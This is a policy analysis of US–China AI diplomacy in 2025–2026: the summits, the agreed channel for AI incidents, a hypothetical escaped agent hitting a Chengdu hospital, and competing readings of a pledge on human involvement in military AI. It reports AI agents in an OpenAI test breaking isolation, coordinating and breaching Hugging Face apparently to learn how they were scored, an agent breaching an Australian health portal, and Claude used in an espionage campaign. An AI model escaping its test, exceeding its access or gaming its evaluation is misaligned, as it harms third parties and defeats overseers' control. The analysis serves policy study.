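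Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House fact sheet covers soybeans, tariffs, fentanyl and rare earths but does not mention AI. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi names five fields with "good potential" for joint work: AI, illegal immigration, telephone and online fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. He did not describe AI as dangerous or propose a meeting about it, and the Chinese account records no reply from Trump on the subject.

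AI was a much larger part of the preparations for Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Two American officials told Chen that it would be at the forefront of a meeting between the two presidents for the first time, although they thought substantive commitments unlikely. On 4 May Trump said he would remind Xi that the United States was ahead in AI (Renshaw 2026, *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads in AI*). Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading for the United States (Reuters, *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*). The talks would cover autonomous systems and the risks of the most advanced models, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*.

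The presidents discussed AI at the Beijing summit, but neither government's main text on the meeting mentions it. The summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 14 May records Xi's call for better use of diplomatic and military channels. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales and new boards for trade and investment.

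The evidence for an agreement on AI comes from officials' statements around the summit. Bessent announced that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. Trump told reporters on the plane that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he answered "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". He replied "Could be, yeah" to a question about biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

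On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Answering a question, he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors.

The two descriptions of the talks suggest different negotiations. Developers of open-weight models would find it hardest to keep powerful models from criminals, because they cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the strongest American ones are available only through their developers' services. Bessent's protocol could therefore restrict Chinese companies more than American ones. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that China would support open-source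 AI and train people in developing countries to use it. He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others.

### Agents in other people's systems

In November 2025, two weeks after the Busan meeting, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state was behind the group; Beijing routinely denies such accusations. The company estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions.

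Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and contacted the authorities, so some American officials probably knew of it before Trump met Xi in Busan. Neither government mentioned it in its account of the meeting. The case showed that AI agents could carry out most of a real intrusion, but it wasn't an accident, because the agents were doing what their operators wanted.

The break-in at Hugging Face was different because nobody had ordered it. It took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and then moved to contain them.

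METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

For diplomats, the most troubling part is that OpenAI did not discover what had happened until a week after the attack ended, even though it had the logs and every reason to check them. Until then, it could not have told the US government, so Washington could not have assured Beijing or anyone else that the attack was an accident.

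Later, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance system, VOA reported. From the outside, such a breach can look like ordinary espionage, and China would have more reason than Australia, an American ally, to suspect it was.

### Why the talks resumed

The dates don't support the idea that accidents pushed the two governments to resume talks, though that was easy to assume after the Hugging Face attack.

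| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce in Busan |
| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 6 May 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports that both governments are considering AI talks |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to hold them |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
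| 20 July 2026 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July 2026 | Reuters reports that the talks will take place in September |

The presidents agreed to talk two months before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack did not prompt the agreement. The accidents don't seem to have set the date of the talks either. Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not. Five people told Chen in July, one day after OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement, that the talks would be in September. They linked the timing to Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September and described the talks as an outcome of the May summit.

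The espionage campaign was disclosed six months before the agreement, early enough to have influenced the decision, but nobody in the reporting on the summit gave it as a reason. An alleged Chinese attack was also at least as strong an argument for tighter controls as for talks.

The trade truce led to the presidents' meeting. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) argued that the trade war and China's rare-earth controls had shifted leverage and exposed weaknesses. Both leaders also faced trouble at home, Trump from inflation and an unpopular war with Iran, and Xi from debt and weak demand. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the calm gave China time to become more self-sufficient in technology and the United States a chance to make its industry less vulnerable. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates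 China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making the treatment of AI more pragmatic.

The truce also influenced who would lead the AI talks. China had suggested Bessent and a vice finance minister, Liao Min, according to one of Chen's sources, although neither official's ministry specialises in AI. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that Bessent and Greer held a video call with He Lifeng on 30 July to prepare for Xi's visit and pressed him on China's commitments. Trade and AI were still on the same agenda in September, when officials resumed where they had "left off in Beijing", as Bessent said in Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026).

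But the truce had been in force for six months before either government was publicly reported to be considering AI talks. The new factor in April was Mythos. White House officials said that systems like it made a "channel of communication" with China essential to avoid conflicts over their use. Bessent also wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which fits concern about Mythos much better than concern about runaway agents, because Mythos could help criminals attack banks.

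These stated reasons do not settle why the talks resumed. Governments want results to announce at a summit, and a promise to hold talks is one of the easiest to produce. Xi had also raised AI in Busan, months before Mythos. Chinese interest in the technical side had been growing for other reasons, as Singer describes. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. By July, one source had told Chen that Beijing wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. American participants had complained of roughly the opposite in 2024.

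Most likely, the truce made talks possible and Mythos made AI a pressing subject for them. If so, the talks depended on calm in the trade dispute but not on a settlement over chips, because Washington and Beijing agreed to them while the equipment controls were in force and the accusations of theft were unresolved. Relying on trade officials made the talks vulnerable. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He would have a tariff fight to manage, and no separate group of AI officials was in place to continue the talks.

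Neither side had settled what the talks should cover. In July, the Brookings Institution published a proposal to limit them to technical risks, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Two of the three excluded subjects were among Beijing's priorities. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expected the two sides to try only to define basic terms, such as "frontier model", at a first meeting.

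The accidents probably had more effect on this agenda than on the decision to talk. In May Bessent spoke of criminals and terrorists, and in September the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, had suggested a "no-blame hotline" for suspected AI incidents on the eve of the May summit, before the Hugging Face attack.

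## The Washington summit of September 2026 and the channel for AI incidents

On the weekend before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for it. Their meeting, the eighth round of trade consultations between the two governments, included a discussion of AI. China's commerce ministry called that discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, in talks that diplomats and security officials held outside any trade negotiation.

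On Sunday 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. He wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Xinhua confirmed in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the two sides had discussed AI but, as Sedensky noted, gave no specifics. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, already called the mechanism an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy, although it was still only an American proposal. China publicly accepted a version of it six days later.

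### Trade officials in charge

The trade consultations gave the two governments a regular occasion to discuss AI. The Geneva talks consisted of one meeting, with no date set for another, whereas the trade teams had held seven rounds before New York and had to keep meeting to maintain the tariff truce. Bessent and He could also take a proposal straight to two presidents who were about to meet. The proposal appeared in both governments' summit texts less than a week after Bessent announced it, while the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons had taken about a year to negotiate. However, officials may have discussed the notification mechanism privately for some time before New York.

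Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that warnings about threats to American payment systems helped draw Treasury Secretary Bessent's attention to AI. Banks feared that advanced models increased the risk of an outage that would hamper their ability to send money. If an AI agent caused such an outage, the Treasury would have to deal with the consequences whether or not it ran the talks with China.

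The drawback is that trade negotiators usually make concessions only in return for others, while a warning about an incident is useful only if it goes out at once and without conditions. Suppose US officials learn on a Friday that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese bank's network, and Bessent is due to press He about soybeans on Monday. A warning that night would help the bank but give He a grievance to raise in the talks. Officials with no part in those talks would have less reason to wait.

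The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, but the two sides extended it by two months, Mint reported. In early November Greer, the US trade representative, urged He to carry out China's past commitments on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, while China complained about American trade restrictions, according to AP's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). The officials who have to settle these complaints by January are also the ones in charge of AI, though neither complaint was about AI incidents.

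Bessent has to promote the American lead in AI while also negotiating about the technology's dangers. In June he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November his department helped direct the new rule on remote access to chips. Chinese officials therefore have reason to suspect that he would tighten the chip controls using what he learned about a Chinese laboratory's failures.

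The trade setting may still protect the AI talks in one respect, because Chinese delegates can raise chips under a separate item and keep them out of the AI discussion, which they could not do in Geneva. It is not public whether they did so in New York. The published accounts name Bessent, Greer and He, none of whom is an AI specialist, and don't describe what technical help they had.

### What the two governments published

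The White House posted its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xinhua published China's list on Saturday in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese list, 26 September |
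|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents |
| Term for the technology | "Super intelligence", which both sides agreed to use | AI throughout |

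Apart from the name, the US and Chinese versions match so closely that officials must have agreed on the wording, as they did for the 2015 cyber agreement. The channel is therefore better documented than the Geneva talks, after which each government mainly published its own complaint. A future Chinese government would find it hard to deny having agreed to the channel.

The Chinese text refers to the "next" exchange, which implies that Beijing counted the New York discussion as the start of the AI Dialogue. The two governments only "agree to establish" the channel, and neither text gives an opening date or names an office to run it. Berkowitz also found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

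The word "benefits" makes the talks broader than the Woodside agreement of 2023, which was about risk. This broader scope may matter most to China. On 28 September Beijing described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A dialogue about benefits would allow Chinese officials to repeat their Geneva proposal for joint research. Trump's officials would probably refuse, since he does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA. The two sides could still exchange views on how hospitals use AI to read scans, for example, without the United States giving up any of that lead.

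The governments disagreed openly only about terminology. After the talks Trump wrote on social media that Xi, like almost everyone else, "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence", Mint reported. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus, which suggests it did not think there was a consensus yet. The term did not appear in China's own list.

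The dispute over the name is trivial for now, since American officials use the new name for AI of every kind. It could cause trouble if someone later reads the American text literally. No agent that has escaped from a test so far is superintelligent as AI researchers use the word, so a government that wanted to stay silent could claim that no "SI incident" had occurred. A one-line definition covering any AI system that acts outside its developer's control would prevent that.

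The summit produced few other breakthroughs. CNA reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Trump still approved the channel, which could be useful even to a president who thinks AI is mostly safe, for example if a foreign agent broke into an American port.

### The military memorandum

In a final paragraph after the eight numbered items on its list, China reported that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that both governments planned to speed up this work.

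The two defence ministries' existing telephone link works only if the receiving side answers, so a new memorandum would be most useful if it required someone to answer. It is unclear from the published sentence whether it will, and the sentence does not mention AI. It is also unclear whether the two militaries have concluded the memorandum since September.

Some events could fall under both the military memorandum and the AI incident channel. For example, the Chinese army runs large hospitals that also treat civilians. If an American AI agent disabled one, a technical office might treat it as an AI incident while Chinese officers treated it as an attack on the army. Two American offices might then send Beijing separate explanations, and any difference between them would look suspicious. The governments would need to decide in advance which office speaks first and how it keeps the other informed.

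### An escaped agent in a hospital network

To see what the incident channel would have to do, suppose an American company is testing whether an AI agent can break into a practice network. At six on a Tuesday evening in California, the agent gets out of the test and onto the internet. It enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in south-western China, where it is nine on Wednesday morning. Within an hour it has locked the hospital's patient records and scans, and doctors are cancelling operations, but nobody at the company has noticed anything.

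The table shows the stages of the case, from the company to the end of the investigation. The right-hand column gives the rules that were public by early December 2026.

| Step | What has to happen | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices that its agent has escaped | No US–China rule, so it depends on the company's own monitoring |
| Report at home | The company tells the US government | Partial, under a California law |
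| Threshold | US officials decide whether the case is serious enough to pass on | None announced |
| Sender and receiver | A named American office contacts a named Chinese one | None announced |
| Message | The Americans describe what happened and how to stop it | None announced |
| Reply | The Chinese office confirms receipt, asks questions and reports what it can see | None announced |
| Follow-up | The two sides exchange findings and fix the flaw | None announced |

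The hospital knows about the damage long before the company knows that it is the cause. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents were probably responsible. With the same delay, an American warning would reach Beijing a week after the hospital cancelled operations.

The channel would therefore work better if the victim's government could also use it to ask questions. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to servers in California on Wednesday afternoon and ask Washington whether an American company was running a test. US officials could ask the few companies with such powerful agents and perhaps have an answer the same day. Bessent has described the channel only as a way for each country to warn the other about its own models. The September texts don't rule out questions, but they don't require the other side to answer them.

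The US government can't tell China about AI incidents it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

California has part of such a system. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. If the doctors in Chengdu managed with paper records and nobody was hurt, the company might not have to report anything under that provision. Any report would go to officials in California, who have no part in the agreement with China.

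Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents to the authorities within one hour. If the hospital came under those rules, the Chinese government could know of a serious incident by mid-morning, while the US government might not learn the cause for two weeks, if ever. The risk of a wrong guess is greatest during that gap.

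Triolo and Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA different ideas of what should set off a warning. Triolo saw unauthorised access as a likely trigger. In the Chengdu case, that occurs when the agent enters the network, before any damage. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which begins only when the records lock. If the company noticed the escape between those two points, only Triolo's trigger could lead to a warning in time to protect the hospital.

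Chan's trigger would produce fewer messages. If American AI agents strayed into Chinese systems 40 times a year and did damage once, Triolo's trigger would produce 40 warnings and Chan's would produce one. With each warning, Washington would be admitting that an American company had lost control of its product, and Beijing could publish the total. Staff who receive dozens of harmless alerts may also react slowly to a serious one. The governments could use both triggers, listing harmless intrusions monthly and calling immediately about harmful ones.

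American officials have not used a consistent threshold. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The fact sheet covers "SI incidents" without qualification, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". The hospital's failure is plainly a serious AI incident, but whether it affects national security is debatable, so under Bessent's original description an American official could decide not to call.

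During the first few hours, nobody may know whether the intrusion is an accident or a deliberate attack. If American officials wait until they are sure the agent escaped by accident, the warning will come too late to be useful. They could instead send it at once, mark the cause as unknown and correct it later.

Triolo thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. A deputy minister who negotiates tariffs would need their help. Someone in Beijing has to understand a message about compromised servers well enough to tell the hospital what to disconnect, and someone in Washington has to know whom to call at the company.

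The choice of office could also affect trust. The US government set up its main testing body for advanced models inside the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls. If that body ran the American end of the channel, Chinese officials might hesitate to tell it how one of their models failed. The Treasury would raise a similar worry for the reasons already given.

The two offices must also be reachable at the same time. Six in the evening in California is nine at night in Washington, when most civil servants have gone home. An American warning sent on 2 October would arrive during China's week-long National Day holiday. Earlier American calls to a Chinese hotline went unanswered, so both ends need a staffed desk. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants quick contact between the leaders if an incident reaches nuclear command and control, and the desk would need a way to connect them within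 minutes.

The first message could be short. The hospital needs to know when the agent got in, which addresses it is using, whether it is still running and whether the company can shut it down. It doesn't need the model's code or an account of how the company trained it.

The difficult part is explaining how the agent entered. If it used a previously unknown flaw in hospital software, American hospitals probably have the same flaw. A full explanation would help Chengdu close the hole, but it could also show Chinese hackers how to get into hospitals in Ohio. The Americans could first send instructions for blocking the agent, then describe the flaw once the software's maker had repaired it everywhere. Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

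Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack could also claim an accident, so the claim alone proves little. Chinese investigators could, however, compare the details with the hospital's own records. If the Americans report that the agent entered at 9.04 from a particular address, and the hospital's logs show the same, then the company's account of the intrusion is genuine, though the logs can't show whether anyone gave the agent an order.

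A useful reply would confirm that the message had arrived, add what hospital staff could see and say that Chinese officials were treating the event as an accident for now. Without a reply, Washington wouldn't know whether the warning had reached anyone who could help the hospital or anyone who was considering retaliation.

After the incident, the hospital would want its records restored and perhaps compensation, and Beijing would want to know that the company had fixed its test. American officials would want the Chinese logs, which could show what the agent did after it got in. Nobody has announced rules for handling these requests.

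The most important rule may be about how a government can use the information it receives. If Beijing reported that a Chinese company's agent had damaged an American hospital, and the Commerce Department could use the report to put the company on its trade blacklist, Beijing would probably not report the next case. The "no-blame hotline" that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI had suggested in May would avoid this problem. But a hospital whose patients had died would object to a promise that protected the company responsible, and US officials would find it hard to defend in public. They could agree to keep incident reports out of export-control decisions while leaving victims free to sue.

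Open-weight models raise a further difficulty. A student in Brazil could lose control of an agent running on a Chinese open-weight model, and the agent could break into an American hospital's computers. The Chinese developer would have no logs and might never know, so Beijing would have nothing to report, even though this would be the kind of incident involving a Chinese model that Bessent described. The two governments would have to decide whether responsibility lies with the country where the model was made or the country where it was running. In this case the model was running in Brazil, which isn't part of the agreement.

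Governments wrote rules for a similar problem in 1986, when they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Both the United States and China have joined it. A country must give notice if an accident may send radioactive material across a border and could affect another country's safety. It has to report the time, place and nature of the accident, and later the cause and likely spread. Each country names a contact point available at all hours and answers further questions promptly where it can.

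Those rules fill most of the empty rows in the table, and they placed little burden on members, since none had to give up a reactor. They would only partly transfer to AI incidents. Monitors in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted to an accident, and a government gains little by hiding an accident it expects its neighbours to discover. An intrusion by an AI agent can look like ordinary hacking, so a government that stayed silent would have a fair chance of never being found out.

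### The speech of 10 November and the exchange that was due

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the AI Dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Treasury released the prepared text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Most of the speech was about trade, but he also described a dialogue meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

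He also said the United States expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, The Straits Times reported. In the September texts, the governments had promised only to exchange views and had not named these topics.

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software, helping someone make a pathogen or escaping a closed test environment. Officials could compare lists of the dangers tested for at almost no risk. The test questions are more sensitive, since a developer who has them can train a model to pass, and some of them describe dangerous procedures. Sharing the results would reveal the most, because each side would learn how advanced the other's models were. American companies do much of this testing themselves, so Bessent would also need their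 consent, or a law, to share anything detailed.

The exchange could make the incident channel more useful. A warning about an escape would need less explaining if both governments' specialists had already compared how they test an agent's ability to escape. A company that catches the behaviour in testing, before release, may never have to send a warning.

Bessent used the word "expect". In the remarks AP quoted from the same dinner, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, spoke of reciprocity and the benefits of cooperation for both countries, but did not take up the offer. More than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two countries had agreed to set up. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about their differences and said their approaches would not always converge.

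The Straits Times reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A voluntary exchange of testing practices is compatible with that view. An agreement that models must pass certain tests before release would be harder to reconcile with it, because a failed test would delay an American product.

The next exchange was due within days of the speech. Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI Dialogue, and VOA expected the talks to take place around or during the summit of Pacific economies there on 18 and 19 November. The experts it interviewed thought that sharing information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's own risk assessments would be enough to show that both governments were serious about the channel. Sisson expected no major breakthrough but thought that even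 a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. There appears to be no public record of a separate session of the AI Dialogue in November, such as a date, participant list or text. Officials may have met without announcing it, the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation about AI as the exchange, or they may have postponed it. Bessent returned from Shenzhen with a different result, about human involvement in military operations, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included it.

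If the two governments wanted the public to know about the incident channel, they could confirm it more easily than a private conversation. They could name the two offices and announce that they had exchanged a test message. Operators of the US–Soviet hotline exchanged test messages every hour. Neither step would reveal anything about AI models or chips. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December and could announce both there.

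## The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 and human involvement in major military actions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. Neither government published anything that day about military uses of AI. Bessent described an agreement on CNBC the next day and, according to The Straits Times, counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

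### Three accounts of the conversation

In his fullest statement, Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described a rule against launching a major military operation without a human involved.

News reports led with different parts of the commitment. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, opened with the limit on autonomous major actions. Frudd (2026), writing for The Epoch Times, opened with human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, a far wider promise.

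Trump was vaguer than Bessent. On Thursday he said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the White House on Friday he said "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. He also spoke of them as still to come, whereas Bessent described something the presidents had already settled. None of Trump's reported remarks on guardrails mentions weapons.

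The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses the word "agreed" once, for an "action plan" on relations between the two countries. It does not use the word for Xi's general remark about keeping AI under human control, which is broad enough to include weapons. A Chinese official could therefore either endorse Bessent's version or decline to endorse it without contradicting Xinhua.

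Beijing does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied what Bessent said. A week after the meeting, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, opened his monthly press conference with announcements about a security seminar, a naval disaster-relief exercise and a peacekeeping exercise with Brunei. He also said that Defence Minister Dong Jun had visited Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November (Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). Dong was therefore in Europe when Xi Jinping, by Bessent's account, accepted a limit on the Chinese armed forces' use of AI. Xi commands those forces and does not need Dong's consent, but Dong's absence makes it less likely that the two sides worked out any military details in Shenzhen.

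The US government has also put little about the agreement in writing. VOA found no mention of the agreement in the statements released after the talks. Rapid Response 47, a White House account on the social network X, posted Bessent's sentence with a clip of the interview. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information but had received no answer by the time it published.

The only evidence so far for the military part of the understanding is an interview with one American official. Trump's and Xi's remarks are consistent with his account, but they would be equally consistent with a conversation in which nobody mentioned weapons.

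Bessent's account should still be taken seriously because he leads for the United States on relations with China, travelled with Trump and spoke a day after the meeting. The promise would also have been easy for Xi to make. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, another Chinese defence spokesman, had called for people to keep control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). Jiang was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

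Because the promise is easy to make, a misunderstanding is also possible. Xi may have made his government's usual general point about human control, and Bessent may have presented it as a military commitment. Beijing filled the gaps in its first account of the Lima meeting within four hours, but two weeks after the Shenzhen meeting it had not published a fuller text.

### The declaration with Putin

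On the same afternoon, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin of Russia, the first time all three had met together. They issued a joint "peace declaration". The three governments published versions that differed mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek (2026), *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words from a 1985 US–Soviet statement, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The rest of the declaration dealt with reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

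They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, although the Pentagon expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was neither ambitious nor binding. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy", Reuters reported.

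The declaration also helps in judging Bessent's account of the AI understanding. It shows that Trump and Xi could put a sentence about weapons into writing that day if their officials had prepared one. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke on CNBC of a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons. The published text on that subject commits the two countries to much less than a listener might have expected.

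### Three cases

The wording on "any military decisions that SI makes" covers every military choice made by software, however small, but calls only for a human to be involved. The wording on "major military actions" covers far fewer events but rules out autonomy in them.

Suppose a general orders 20 cruise missiles to strike an enemy air base. Software has planned the routes and proposed the aim points, and the general has approved them. The strike is major, but a person ordered it, so it satisfies both phrases. Near the base, however, the computer in one missile detects that its target hangar is empty and turns towards a parked bomber, without any person taking part in the choice. That change breaks the understanding under the "any" phrase, but under the "major" phrase it is a detail of an operation that a human launched.

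An air-defence battery in automatic mode might detect a drone and fire within five seconds. If an officer was watching and could have cancelled the shot, this complies with the "any" phrase only if watching counts as involvement. If the officer was away, it does not comply. The "major" phrase probably doesn't apply in either case, because shooting down one drone is a small action. Navies have used automatic air-defence guns such as the American Phalanx for decades, and would be reluctant to accept a rule requiring them to be switched off whenever nobody was at the console.

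Nobody can know beforehand which shots will turn out to be major. If the object is a passenger aircraft, the same five-second decision could start an international crisis. "Major" seems to refer to the size of an action, but a small action could just as well start an unintended war.

Human involvement does not guarantee a better outcome. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had wrongly classified the jet as an enemy missile. The soldiers accepted the classification and fired, so the shootdown would have complied with everything Bessent described.

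In a final example, a colonel releases 100 drones over a valley with orders to attack any armoured vehicle they find in the next hour. Software makes a military decision each time it chooses a vehicle, so the "any" phrase would forbid the swarm unless someone supervised it. It is unclear whether the "major" phrase would forbid it too. If the release counts as the action, a person took it. The software acted alone if each attack counts separately, but destroying one vehicle is hardly major. The swarm would break a rule with the "major" phrase only if the two governments counted its attacks together as one large action carried out by software alone.

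| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike that a general orders | Allowed, unless a missile changes target by itself | Allowed |
| Automatic air defence, officer watching | Allowed if the power to cancel counts as involvement | Allowed, probably too small to count |
| Automatic air defence, nobody watching | Forbidden | Probably allowed, unless the shot proves to be major |
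| Swarm that a colonel releases and that picks its own targets | Forbidden unless someone supervises it | Unclear |

Bessent's remaining version, about *launching* a major operation, would permit every case in the table.

The "any" phrase, read literally, would forbid equipment that armed forces already use, so the presidents probably did not mean it that way. If the requirement covered only the decision to launch a campaign, it would forbid almost nothing, since no army is known to be planning to let software make that decision. To restrict anything that generals want, the two governments would have to agree on a meaning in between. For instance, they could agree that a person must approve each target that is a crewed ship, a crewed aircraft or something on the other country's territory.

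Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raised the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. The Trump administration has not said which. Existing national rules offer little help because the Pentagon's directive and China's UN papers classify weapons rather than operations, and neither defines a major action.

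### Wider than Lima, but weaker

The Lima sentence of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, also covers conventional war. If China attacked the American base on Guam with conventional warheads, the attack would fall outside the Lima sentence but would clearly be a major military action. A war between the two countries, over Taiwan for example, would more likely begin with a conventional attack than with a nuclear strike.

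The "any" phrase would also cover parts of the nuclear system that the presidents left out at Lima. If software judged whether a missile warning was real, as Stanislav Petrov had to in 1983, that would be a military decision by AI, and a person would have to take part in it.

In other respects the Lima understanding is stronger. Both governments published its sentence on nuclear weapons in identical English, and it requires human "control" rather than "involvement". An officer who presses "confirm" whenever the computer prompts him is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The Lima sentence also has a clearer scope, since no one could seriously dispute whether a country had used a nuclear weapon, whereas governments could argue for months over whether a clash between two groups of drones was "major".

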